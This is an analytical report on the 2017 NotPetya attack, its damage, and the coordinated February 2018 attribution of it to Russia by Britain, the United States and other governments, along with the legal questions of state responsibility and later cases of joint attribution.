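# NotPetya and Coordinated Public Attribution of Cyber Operations

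## The NotPetya attack and the questions it raised about responsibility

NotPetya was a destructive computer program that spread out of Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and disabled computers at companies, public bodies and hospitals around the world. In February 2018 the United States, the United Kingdom and several other governments publicly blamed the Russian military for it, and Russia denied the charge. The governments made the accusation on their own authority, since no court had heard the case and no international body had investigated it.

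They have since done so repeatedly for other operations, often together. When several governments blame the same actor for the same operation and agree on the timing or content of their statements, the practice is called coordinated attribution. Such statements clearly carry political weight, but it is harder to say whether they can also establish that a state broke a rule. NotPetya is a good case for examining this question because hardly anyone disputes that the attack did great harm, yet no international court has ruled on who was responsible.

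### The attack

The most detailed public account of the day is the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It needs some care because an indictment contains what prosecutors believe they can prove, and the department's accompanying press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), calls the charges "merely accusations". But the prosecutors' account of the mechanics agrees with what security companies had found in 2017. ESET, a Slovak firm, traced the intruders' hidden access back to 15 May of that year, Cisco's Talos group traced it to April, and the prosecutors give dates in both months. The agreement is not wholly independent, since the department thanks Talos for its help. Outsiders cannot check the intruders' identities in the same way.

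The intruders got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses used to send tax information to the government. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, in a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a research database, note that M.E.Doc was one of only two programs approved for companies working with the government. Customers' computers regularly fetched updates from a central server. According to the US Department of Justice, the intruders gained access to the program's code and added their own code to updates on 14 April, 15 May and 21 June 2017. Nothing visible happened at first. The April addition collected the official registration numbers of the organisations using the program, so that the intruders could tell whose computers they had reached.

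Then, on 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, the attackers diverted traffic meant for the update server to a machine they controlled in France. From about 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time, computers that requested an update received NotPetya. This was a supply-chain attack, in which the first victims were infected simply by accepting an update from their usual supplier.

Once on a computer, the program looked for others on the same network. It took passwords from the computer's memory with a freely available tool, Mimikatz, and used them to log in to other machines as a legitimate user. It also carried EternalBlue, code that breaks into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing system, without a password. The US National Security Agency had kept EternalBlue for its own use until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released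 a fix on 14 March, but many organisations had not installed it, even after another malicious program, WannaCry, exploited the same flaw in May.

Installing the security update did not fully protect a company either. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study by economists at the US Federal Reserve, points out that NotPetya could take passwords from one computer that lacked the update and use them to enter computers that had it. A company that had updated nearly all of its computers could still lose them.

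Unlike WannaCry, which had spread across the open internet, NotPetya spread only to networks to which it already had a connection. It reached other countries because companies connect their offices. Firms that had never used M.E.Doc were infected through virtual private networks, the encrypted private links between one organisation's systems and another's, and multinationals were infected through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The malware spread quickly. According to the US Department of Justice, the first computer at Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, was infected at about 7:23 in the morning local time. That was 14:23 in Moscow, little more than two hours after the first deliveries in Ukraine and an hour before the last. The infection arrived through a link to another organisation that already had it.

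It is unclear whether NotPetya's authors wanted it to spread so far. US prosecutors allege that they designed it to spread to connected networks belonging to other victims. Crosignani and colleagues describe the wider spread as inadvertent, and ESET thought at the time that the authors had underestimated what they had built. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. In a country with many foreign subsidiaries, a program that follows every private connection it finds will spread abroad even if nobody intends it to, and its authors could have foreseen this.

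Infected computers displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The note imitated Petya, an extortion program that had circulated in 2016, and NotPetya got its name because it first looked like a new version of that program. Petya's operators could restore a victim's files after payment, but NotPetya's could not. NotPetya encrypted files along with the part of the disk that a computer needs in order to start, and Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp report that no key to reverse this is known to have existed. It was a wiper, a program for destroying data, disguised as extortion. This was an early clue to who was behind it. Victims soon stop paying extortionists who cannot restore their files, so the fake note suggested that this was not ordinary crime, though it did not prove that a state was responsible.

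### The damage

The day after the attack, ESET estimated that about 80 per cent of infections were in Ukraine, where the malware hit banks, ministries, airports, power companies and the Kyiv metro. But the best-documented losses are those of foreign companies, because listed companies have to report such losses to investors.

Crosignani and colleagues collected the costs that eight companies reported from the attack, which total about $1.8 billion. Merck, the American drug maker, put its 2017 costs at about $670 million and could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines. FedEx lost about $400 million through its European subsidiary TNT Express, where staff were still doing part of their work by hand six weeks later. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost about $300 million and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The food company Mondelez recorded $180 million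 in costs, and the other four companies reported smaller amounts. Merck and Mondelez then spent years in dispute with their insurers over the costs.

NotPetya also reached Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer. *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) reports that Russia, in denying involvement, noted that Russian computers had been infected too. This is weak evidence of innocence, because a program that spreads by itself through business connections can infect computers in its creators' own country unless someone programs it not to.

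The most quoted estimate of the total damage, more than $10 billion, is a White House figure given by Tom Bossert, who was President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack. The US Treasury Department, announcing sanctions in March 2018, put the damage at "billions of dollars". The losses that companies reported add up to far less than Bossert's figure, but the attack also hurt firms that never had the program on their computers, because their suppliers could not make or ship anything. Using a database of trading relationships between large companies, Crosignani and colleagues estimated that these customers lost $7.3 billion, about four times what the directly hit companies reported. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), the peer-reviewed version of the work, keeps the fourfold ratio.

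The two sums add up to roughly $9 billion, excluding Ukrainian victims, public bodies and unlisted firms. Bossert's total is therefore plausible if it includes indirect losses of this kind, but there is much less public evidence for it if he meant only direct costs.

Some of the harm cannot sensibly be measured in money. Heritage Valley's cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems were down for about a week, and staff could not open patient histories or earlier laboratory results.

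### Three meanings of attribution

Harm on this scale makes people ask who did it. Answering that question is usually called "attribution", but the word has three meanings that are easy to confuse. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), a group of Chinese and European lawyers, distinguish technical, political and legal attribution. Political attribution is more commonly called "public attribution", which is the better name here because the essential thing is that a government says openly who was responsible.

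Technical attribution uses forensic and intelligence evidence to link an operation to particular machines, tools, people or groups. For NotPetya, this began within days. ESET tied the program to a group it called TeleBots, and other researchers also concluded that whoever released NotPetya had carried out the earlier KillDisk attacks, which had wiped computers at Ukrainian companies and public institutions. The group is now best known as Sandworm. These names are researchers' labels for a recurring pattern of tools and habits, and identifying the organization behind them is a further step. US prosecutors did this in 2020, when they identified Sandworm as the GRU's Unit 74455 and located the unit in a building in Khimki, near Moscow, that its officers call "the Tower". Inferring who carried out an attack from the tools used can lead to mistakes, and the same prosecutors allege that the unit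 sometimes imitated the malware of other groups, including a North Korean one, to mislead investigators.

Public attribution is a government's official statement that a named state or group carried out an operation. In February 2018, British ministers and the White House attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, and other governments joined them. Chen and colleagues observe that such statements often rest on intelligence or geopolitical assessments rather than on formal legal standards. The statements read much the same whether the evidence behind them is excellent or poor. The 2020 indictment is also partly a public attribution, because it is an official accusation, with far more detail than usual. But a court would decide whether six men committed crimes under American law, and a conviction would not be a judgment against Russia.

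Legal attribution treats conduct as a state's own act under the law of state responsibility. The rules are set out in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, and lawyers regard most of them as binding custom. Under Article 4, the acts of a state's organs are acts of the state, and a military intelligence unit is clearly an organ. Article 7 extends this to officers who exceed their orders while acting in their official capacity. If Unit 74455 released NotPetya, the release was legally an act of the Russian state, even if an officer exceeded his orders in that capacity.

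This makes NotPetya an easier case than most. Many cyber operations come from hackers outside the government, and the accuser must then also show, for instance, that the state instructed, directed or controlled them. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, set a demanding test for this in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), requiring "effective control". If a GRU unit carried out the attack, attributing it to Russia takes little legal argument. The accuser mainly has to prove that the unit did it, which Russia denies.

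### Why naming the author is only half of a legal claim

Even undisputed attribution would not show that Russia did anything unlawful. The articles of 2001 define an internationally wrongful act by two elements: the conduct must be attributable to a state, and it must breach an obligation that binds that state. Either can be present without the other. Had a GRU officer spent 27 June merely reading M.E.Doc's website, the conduct would have been Russia's and would have broken nothing. Had a criminal gang with no ties to any government released NotPetya, the damage would have been identical, but the release would not have been Russia's act. (Some lawyers would still ask whether a state did enough to stop a gang working from its territory, but that is a separate complaint.)

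When both elements are present, the responsible state must stop the wrongful act and make good the damage, and the injured state may take countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, meant to make the wrongdoer comply, such as suspending a treaty obligation owed to it. Chen and colleagues insist that a political attribution cannot by itself justify countermeasures, because countermeasures require an actual wrongful act by the target state. A government that announces "Russia did it" has addressed the first element. It must still say which obligation NotPetya breached, and most of the accusers did not. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that only Estonia and, later, the European Union mentioned international law directly when they condemned the attack.

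A government can also criticise an operation without claiming that it broke the law. In 2015 experts from twenty states, including Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom, agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, which the UN General Assembly endorsed. Under one of these UN cyber norms, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure contrary to their obligations under international law. NotPetya looks like exactly the kind of operation this norm was meant to prevent. But a state owes no reparation for ignoring a voluntary norm, and the victim states gain no right to take countermeasures. They may still protest, expel diplomats or cut off aid, which are lawful whether or not a norm has been ignored.

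The line between norms and binding rules is less clear than this suggests. The norm on infrastructure refers to existing legal obligations, so the same attack can violate both a norm and a binding rule. A government that calls an operation "reckless" or "irresponsible" therefore leaves open which kind of violation it is alleging, and it may prefer to do so.

### No court with the power to decide

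A domestic court can decide a dispute over facts and law and require the defendant to appear, but no court has that general power over states. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, whether for a single dispute, through a treaty clause, or by a standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Russia has never made such a declaration, and it had no reason to agree to a case about NotPetya.

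The remaining possibility was to sue under a treaty clause that gave the Court jurisdiction. Ukraine had done this in January 2017, when it sued Russia under two treaties to which both belonged, one on the financing of terrorism and one on racial discrimination. But a claimant can use this route only if its grievance fits the subject of the treaty, and no treaty in force between the two countries both dealt with state cyber operations in general and sent disputes about them to the Court.

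The Security Council can impose sanctions and set up investigations that bind every member of the UN, but Russia, as one of its five permanent members, can veto them. Russia could also veto any Council measure to enforce a judgment against it by the International Court of Justice. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. National courts can try individual officers if police arrest them, but state immunity generally protects Russia itself from proceedings over what its armed forces do.

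International law has always had this gap, and ordinarily each state judges for itself, in the first instance, whether another has wronged it. It does so at its own risk, because a government that takes countermeasures against the wrong country, or over something that was not a breach, commits a wrongful act itself. Other states have no duty to accept its judgment. Before acting themselves, they would need a finding, meaning a conclusion about who did what and which rule it broke that they can treat as settled enough to act on. The familiar way to get one is adjudication, in which a tribunal hears both sides and issues a binding decision. No tribunal was likely to do this for NotPetya, which left open the question of who else could determine, with effect, that a rule had been broken.

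## What each government said in February 2018

Ukraine was the first government to accuse Russia, through its security service, within days of the attack. *NotPetya* (2017), an entry in the catalogue of cyber operations kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists that announcement among the official attributions. But Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists and had already accused Moscow of attacking its power grid, so other governments could treat the claim as coming from one side in a war. Western governments waited more than seven months to accuse Russia publicly.

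Security companies did much of the public investigation in the meantime. *Case studies in the attribution of cyber operations* (Kenny, 2020) credits two of them, ESET and the American firm FireEye, with finding forensic connections between NotPetya and Sandworm. Kenny, a specialist in international law, complains that governments often fail to separate linking an operation to a group from linking that group to a state. Intelligence agencies are usually better placed than companies to make the second link.

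At least one agency had reached a conclusion well before February. Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* mentions a reported CIA finding from November 2017. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* dates the CIA's attribution to January 2018, which is probably when the press learned of it. The CIA blamed hackers connected to the GRU, with "high" confidence according to Motherboard. The US government nevertheless said nothing in public until February, probably because it had been unwilling to make the accusation rather than because it knew too little.

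### The announcements of 15 and 16 February

Britain spoke first, on Thursday 15 February. In the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, Lord Ahmad, the minister for cyber security, said the government judged that "the Russian Government, specifically the Russian military" was responsible. According to a note to editors, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers then concluded from that assessment and "the broader context" that the Kremlin was responsible too.

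The technical agency therefore vouched only for the claim about the military. Ministers themselves added the claim about the Kremlin, without describing the context they relied on. This addition matters more politically than legally, because it rules out blaming a rogue unit. Reports also differ on how the note expressed its level of certainty. The Foreign Office's website has "high confidence assessment", which The Washington Times (2018) also quoted that day, while Computer Weekly has "highest level of assessment". Journalists may have received two versions.

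Denmark's defence minister, Claus Hjort Frederiksen, followed on the same day, saying the attack pointed "directly back to the Russian state and the Russian military", according to Motherboard. He credited intelligence agencies in Britain, Denmark and elsewhere with the discovery, according to an Associated Press report that Courthouse News published as *UK Blames Russian Military for 'Malicious' Cyberattack*. He also said the attack should "be compared with a military attack". Denmark had an interest in the matter because Maersk is Danish.

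Canada was much more guarded. Its signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE, 2018), assessed that "actors in Russia were responsible for developing NotPetya". That description could fit people with no connection to the Russian government, and it leaves open who released the malware, which may not have been its developers. CSE condemned the use of NotPetya without naming the user, and restated Canada's opposition to "reckless and destructive criminal activities", an odd way to describe a military operation. The Canadian position was weaker than the British one, and IT World Canada's *UK says Russian military to blame for NotPetya malware* fairly called it "more nuanced".

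The White House issued its statement that afternoon, hours after London, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Press Secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders said the Russian military had launched "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Her statement, reproduced in The Cipher Brief's *Sanctions for NotPetya?*, tied the attack to a Kremlin effort to destabilise Ukraine and promised "international consequences". The United States made one of the strongest accusations but offered the least support for it, as Sanders cited no agency or confidence level and did not explain how the government knew.

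An official would not tell Government Executive what the consequences would be, saying only, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (*White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018). Computerworld New Zealand's *Australia, US blame Russia for 'NotPetya' cyber attack* (2018) reported that the White House was reviewing a range of options. The Treasury imposed sanctions a month later.

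Angus Taylor, Australia's minister for law enforcement and cyber security, issued a statement dated 16 February. Computerworld New Zealand was already reporting it at 9:10 that morning, when it was still the evening of the 15th in London. The Australian Government (2018) condemned "Russia's use" of the malware, but formally judged that "Russian state sponsored actors" were responsible. That phrase could equally describe a GRU unit or private hackers whom the state pays or protects. Taylor said the judgement was based on advice from Australian intelligence agencies and consultation with the United States and the United Kingdom.

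New Zealand's statement, the GCSB's *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*, was also issued on 16 February. In it, Andrew Hampton, head of the GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency, said that the agency's international partners had attributed the attack to the Russian government, but he did not claim that the GCSB had itself assessed who was responsible. He supported the partners "in calling out this sort of reckless and malicious cyber activity". He said NotPetya had no reported direct impact in New Zealand, although some organisations were disrupted while they updated their systems.

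The three Baltic states responded differently to Britain's attribution. Estonia's foreign minister, Sven Mikser, condemned Russia's attack on Ukraine and called on Russia to comply with international law, as The Baltic Times' *Estonia condemns Russia's cyberattack against Ukraine* (2018) reported. Latvia's foreign ministry tweeted that it was "deeply concerned about the findings of UK &US attribution", in a message that Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp reproduce. Lithuania's deputy defence minister, Kerza, applauded the British decision in an interview with a news agency. According to the Lithuania Tribune's *Disclosed Russian links to NotPetya attack allow compensation claims*, he said that "a legal precedent is being formed" and wanted states to compensate victims by freezing the assets of those responsible. Norway, Sweden and Finland issued statements of support, and Kenny also counts the Netherlands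 as a supporter.

### How the statements differed

Of the American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand statements, only the American one, from the White House, blamed the Russian military. Newspapers tended to treat the statements as one accusation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Nations United in Blaming Russia for NotPetya* reported that the four "all blame the Russian military". (The Five Eyes, which share intelligence, are those four countries and Britain.)

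| Government | Whom it blamed | Stated certainty | Stated grounds | Rule or principle invoked | Consequence threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 15 Feb | Russian government, "specifically the Russian military" | "Almost certainly" (for the military) | NCSC assessment and "the broader context" | Ukrainian sovereignty | General promise to impose costs on attackers |
| Denmark, 15 Feb (minister's remarks) | Russian state and military | None reported | Work of British, Danish and other intelligence agencies | None reported; comparison with a military attack | None reported |
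| Canada, 15 Feb | "Actors in Russia" | None | CSE's own assessment | None | None |
| United States, 15 Feb | Russian military | None; asserted as fact | None | None | "International consequences" |
| Australia, 16 Feb | "Russian state sponsored actors" | None | Australian intelligence advice; consultation with US and UK | None | None |
| New Zealand, 16 Feb | Russian government, according to its partners | None | Partners' attribution | None | None |
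| Estonia, 15 Feb | Russia | None | None of its own; followed the British announcement | International law; Ukrainian sovereignty | None |
| Lithuania, 15 Feb (minister's remarks) | Russia, by endorsing the British announcement | None | British announcement | "Legal precedent" | Proposed asset freezes to pay victims |
| Latvia, 16 Feb | No one directly; cited the British and American attribution | None | British and American findings | "Responsible state behaviour" | None |

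Only one agency, in Britain, publicly gave a confidence level for its conclusion. Kenny summarises the group as attributing the attack "with high confidence", which readers could easily take to mean that several governments had separately reached that level of certainty. They may have done so in private.

None of the Five Eyes governments named the GRU or Sandworm, although Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp write that all five attributed the attack to Sandworm. International Business Times UK reported that Lord Ahmad had blamed Russian military intelligence, but he had said only "the Russian military". Readers who already knew the security companies' research, or the reports about the CIA, could infer the name. The Justice Department's indictment came more than two years later.

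Estonia appealed to international law, but the other governments said little about the law. Britain spoke of "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty" without saying whether this was a legal complaint, and Latvia's phrase "responsible state behaviour" comes from the UN cyber norms.

Most of the threats were vague. Britain spoke of "imposing costs" on attackers, but Lord Ahmad had used nearly the same sentence about a North Korean operation two months earlier, so it may not have been a specific warning to Russia. Only the White House promised a response to this attack in particular, and it declined to say what the response would be. The asset freezes were only a proposal by Kerza, a deputy minister. He also said that the guilty parties "should be identified", which suggests that part of that work remained to be done.

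### Counting the accusers

Sources disagree on how many governments attributed NotPetya to Russia. Kenny counts five that attributed the attack and eight that supported them. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, working with the EuRepoC database, also count thirteen governments in total, but their list differs from Kenny's, and they treat nine as accusers. The Council on Foreign Relations' catalogue lists seven accusers. Segal (2018), one of the Council's own experts, counted six at the time in *Cyber Week in Review*. His count leaves out Estonia, Lithuania and Ukraine, and includes Canada and New Zealand, which the catalogue omits.

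| Government | Kenny | Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp | Council on Foreign Relations | Segal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, US, Australia, Denmark | Accused | Accused | Accused | Accused |
| Canada | Accused | Accused | Not listed | Accused |
| New Zealand | Supported | Accused | Not listed | Accused |
| Estonia, Lithuania | Supported | Accused | Accused | Not listed |
| Ukraine | Not listed | Accused | Accused | Not listed |
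| Finland, Latvia, Norway, Sweden | Supported | Supported | Not listed | Not listed |
| Netherlands | Supported | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

None of the four explains how they classified the statements, but the texts suggest reasons. Kenny seems to have divided governments by whether they claimed to have made their own assessment. Canada did, so it counts as an accuser despite its weak wording. New Zealand, Estonia and Lithuania relied on others, so they count as supporters. His table lists coordinated attributions, so it omits Ukraine, which had accused Russia on its own months earlier.

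The Council on Foreign Relations lists governments that blamed "Russian state-sponsored actors". Canada did not go that far, which may be why it is not on the list, and New Zealand only repeated what its partners had concluded. Estonia's foreign minister, Mikser, condemned the attack as Russia's, but he did not claim that Estonia had itself established Russia's responsibility. Lithuania is harder to count as an accuser. Kerza praised the British for naming Russia and called for further work, so his statement was one of support, though it included an unusually ambitious legal idea.

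Press reports further blurred the difference between independent attribution and support for partners' findings. SecurityWeek's *U.S., Canada, Australia Attribute NotPetya Attack to Russia* opened by saying that New Zealand had joined in "officially blaming Russia", but later noted that New Zealand's position seemed to rest solely on information from its partners. Both sentences are defensible, but someone who reads only the opening will mistake New Zealand's position for an independent judgement.

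All four lists include Britain, the United States, Australia and Denmark. These were the only governments in the February group that blamed the Russian state, or people it sponsored, in their own name. All but Australia said the Russian military was responsible.

### How the governments coordinated

Australia's cyber ambassador spoke publicly about the arrangement in April 2018. That month, the technology site ZDNet published an article headlined "Blaming Russia for NotPetya Was Coordinated Diplomatic Action", which Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp quote as describing "the largest coordinated attribution of its kind to date". This confirms that the governments planned the announcements together, but not who proposed them, which governments saw the underlying intelligence, or whether any government declined to take part.

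Australia acknowledged consulting Washington and London before reaching its judgement. Canada's statement began by saying that "many" of its allies and partners had made statements about NotPetya. IT World Canada reported that CSE issued it in the morning, before the White House issued its statement, when Britain and Denmark were the only Western governments that had publicly blamed Russia. CSE may have meant older or more general statements, or it may have written the sentence knowing what was due to come out later that day.

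The wording of the statements is also similar. Lord Ahmad's department said that the primary targets were "Ukrainian financial, energy and government sectors" and that an "indiscriminate design" had made the malware spread. New Zealand used both phrases almost word for word. Canada listed the same three sectors and used "indiscriminately", and the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Even without coordination, New Zealand could have copied the British text, which was released several hours earlier. Either way, the resemblance is a reason not to treat the descriptions as separate evidence.

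Officials may have made some of the arrangements in Brussels, where NATO's defence ministers were meeting that week. Hjort Frederiksen made his remarks at the meeting. Britain's defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, also attended, and accused Russia of "undermining democracy" and "weaponizing information" on the day of the British announcement. The meeting would have given the British and the Danes a convenient occasion, but there is no public evidence that they chose the date because of it.

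The group consisted of the Five Eyes and a number of northern European countries, several of them neighbours of Russia. The Lithuania Tribune named Italy, Israel, Serbia, Hungary, Romania, Poland, Argentina, the Czech Republic and Germany among the countries that NotPetya hit hardest, and none of them appears in any of the four lists. New Zealand, which had no reported direct impact, appears in three. Existing intelligence and security ties explain the group's membership much better than the distribution of damage does. A country without such ties might have suffered heavy losses and still had little basis for an accusation, because it could not check what the British and American agencies knew.

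### Russia's reply

Russia rejected the accusation on the day Britain made it. Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, told reporters "We categorically deny the accusations" and called them baseless and part of a "Russophobic campaign", according to the Associated Press. The Russian embassy in London gave a longer answer, reported by the state news agency TASS in *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). The embassy said that Lord Ahmad's claim was "not backed by any evidence". It added that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had proposed expert consultations on cybersecurity to his British counterpart, Boris Johnson, in Moscow on 22 December 2017 and had received no reply. The embassy argued that Britain would have accepted the proposal if it had concrete evidence.

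The complaint about evidence was partly right. None of the February statements contained forensic material that outsiders could examine, and the White House did not say which agency had done the work. But a government can withhold evidence, and the reports about the CIA suggest that the United States had an intelligence assessment. The argument about consultations is much weaker. Lavrov made the offer eight weeks before the British accusation, and it concerned cybersecurity between the two countries generally. Britain could also have had excellent evidence against the GRU without wanting to show Russian experts how it got that evidence.

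In these reports, neither Peskov nor the embassy suggested who else might have carried out the attack, though Russia could deny the charge without naming another culprit. Outsiders could not inspect the evidence behind the accusation, and Russia's denial included no evidence for them to check.

### What had changed since WannaCry

The same group of countries had tried this method once before, in December 2017, when several governments blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack of that May. Kenny counts Britain, the United States and Australia as accusers, with New Zealand, Denmark and Japan in support. His table leaves out Canada, although CSE published its own statement on the attribution of WannaCry. Adding Canada brings the total to seven, compared with his thirteen for NotPetya. Denmark, which had supported the WannaCry accusation, accused Russia directly over NotPetya. Japan does not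 appear in any of the lists for February.

The governments had not become noticeably faster. They took about seven months to name a culprit for WannaCry and slightly longer for NotPetya.

Lord Ahmad made both the British announcement about NotPetya and the earlier one about WannaCry. In the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017), he said it was "highly likely" that "North Korean actors known as the Lazarus Group" were behind the attack. He named the hackers but left their relationship to the North Korean government vague. For NotPetya, he named the Russian government and its military but not the hackers. The NCSC's certainty had also risen from "highly likely" to "almost certainly". The February accusation was therefore more direct, although it gave security specialists less information about which group the agency had in mind.

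Britain's complaint was also now largely about harm to another state. WannaCry had disrupted 48 trusts of Britain's own National Health Service. British companies suffered losses from NotPetya, but ministers said its main targets were Ukrainian and complained about disregard for Ukraine's sovereignty.

Accusing Russia was also a bigger diplomatic step than accusing North Korea, which was already under heavy international sanctions. International Business Times UK believed this was the first time Britain had directly blamed Russia for a specific cyberattack. Axios found the American statement notable because the Trump White House had been reluctant to criticise Moscow.

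However, Britain said less about the law than it had in December. The WannaCry announcement included the sentence "International law applies online as it does offline." Lord Ahmad left it out in February, when he was accusing a state's armed forces directly and had more reason to use it. He did not identify, in either announcement, an obligation that the attack had breached.

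## What makes an attribution coordinated, and how far the practice has spread

Coordinated attribution requires governments to agree beforehand. Two governments may blame the same state for the same operation without coordinating, because one may have read the other's announcement and agreed with it. Governments rarely make prior agreements public, so outsiders usually have to infer coordination from release times and shared phrases.

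*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan. Rupp and Paulus found that these states took part in attributions that several governments had prepared together, supported another state's attribution (with or without their own assessment), or endorsed one afterwards. A late endorsement adds an accuser but needs no prior agreement, so it is not really coordination.

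### The forms of coordination

For WannaCry and NotPetya, each government published its own statement. This let each one choose its wording, so Canada could be much more guarded than the White House.

Governments that issue a single joint statement must agree on every sentence, including how confidently they assign blame. The British and Dutch governments issued one in October 2018, blaming the GRU for a series of operations. The most cautious signatory can delay all the others, which is probably why larger groups have tended to publish separately.

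The European Union and NATO can also speak for their members. The EU does this through its High Representative, who is in effect its foreign minister, and NATO through the North Atlantic Council, its main political body. Both normally need the agreement of every member (27 in the EU, 32 in NATO), so their statements carry a lot of political weight. But most of those governments will have relied on what a few others showed them, not on investigations of their own.

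A supporting statement commits its issuer to less than making the attribution itself would. In 2025 Czechia blamed APT31, a hacking group associated with China's Ministry of State Security, for breaking into its foreign ministry. The European Union (2025) declared its solidarity and wrote that "Czechia determined" who was responsible, presenting the finding as Czechia's own. The EU had been more guarded in 2022, when Albania had just broken off relations with Iran over an attack on its public services. The opening of that declaration expressed solidarity and "concern" but named no culprit.

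Finally, cybersecurity agencies publish joint technical advisories, which mostly tell the people who run networks how intruders get in, what traces they leave and how to keep them out. The advisories often name the culprit so that defenders can look up what else is known about the same hackers. When a cyber agency co-signs advice on securing routers that blames China, it is debatable whether its government has accused China, since no minister has signed the accusation. Rupp and Paulus count these documents as attributions. They found that the four states had recently coordinated mostly through joint statements and advisories, so a count of ministers' announcements alone would miss many attributions.

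### The cases after NotPetya

The table lists the main cases. Kenny's figures for 2018 separate accusers from supporters, but no equally careful count covers the later ones.

| Date | Accused | Operation | Who took part | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Russia's GRU | Several attacks since 2015 | 7 states accused; 13 states, the EU and NATO supported | Parallel statements; one British-Dutch text |
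| December 2018 | APT10, linked to China's Ministry of State Security | Theft of business information | 5 states accused; 10 supported | Parallel statements |
| February 2020 | Russia's GRU | Attack on Georgian websites | About 20 states | Parallel statements |
| April 2021 | Russia's foreign intelligence service | SolarWinds espionage | United States, Britain and other allies; EU and NATO in solidarity | Parallel and supporting statements |
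| July 2021 | Hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security | Microsoft Exchange break-ins | Five Eyes, Japan and others; EU and NATO in weaker terms | Parallel and supporting statements |
| May 2022 | Russia | Viasat satellite network | United States, Britain and other partners; EU | Parallel statements; EU statement |
| May 2024 | APT28, part of Russia's GRU | German and Czech targets | Germany and Czechia; EU and NATO | National, EU and NATO statements |
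| August 2025 | Chinese companies serving the state | Salt Typhoon espionage | Agencies from 13 countries | Technical advisory |
| July 2026 | Russia's FSB | Polish power grid and other targets | Britain and EU; NATO | National, EU and NATO statements; technical advisory |
| October 2026 | Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese firm | Break-ins at critical infrastructure | American agencies and foreign partners | Technical advisory |

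The October 2018 campaign was larger than the NotPetya one and better supported. In April, Dutch officers had caught four GRU men with equipment for breaking into the Wi-Fi network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, and in October the Dutch government made the case public. Britain's NCSC attributed four attacks to the GRU with "high confidence", and Britain called them a flagrant violation of international law. The United States indicted GRU officers.

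Individual governments also changed roles. Kenny records that New Zealand, which had relied on its partners' findings in February, now cited a "robust attribution process" of its own. Denmark had accused Russia over NotPetya but only supported this attribution. Germany and the Netherlands accused Russia in October but only supported the accusation against China in December. A country's role therefore seems to depend on the case. It may have less evidence about one operation than another, or more to lose by offending one of the accused.

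In February 2020 about twenty governments blamed the GRU for an attack that had defaced thousands of Georgian websites the previous October. Britain and the United States named the GRU's Unit 74455, which they had not done in their NotPetya statements. The EU also condemned the attack but did not name Russia.

The two cases of 2021 show how an accusation can weaken as more governments join. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, for SolarWinds, in which spies hid code in updates to widely used network-management software. The EU expressed solidarity and presented Russia's responsibility as an American assessment. Three months later Britain announced that it "and allies" held the Chinese state responsible for a pattern of hacking that included break-ins to Microsoft's Exchange email servers, but only some of those allies did. The EU, as it recalled in its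 statement on Czechia, had urged the Chinese authorities to act against malicious activity "undertaken from their territory", a request that could also be made of a state that had failed to control its criminals. NATO acknowledged individual allies' conclusions.

The EU became much more direct about blaming Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. About an hour before the invasion began, attackers disabled modems on a satellite network owned by Viasat, an American company, which cut off users in Ukraine and disrupted the remote monitoring of German wind turbines. In May 2022 the EU itself blamed Russia for the attack. In May 2024, after hackers broke into email accounts of the German Social Democrats' leadership, the *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the EU* condemned "the Russia-controlled" APT28. According to a news report carried by Nordot, NATO issued its own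 condemnation the same day, and Germany's foreign minister had blamed a GRU unit shortly before.

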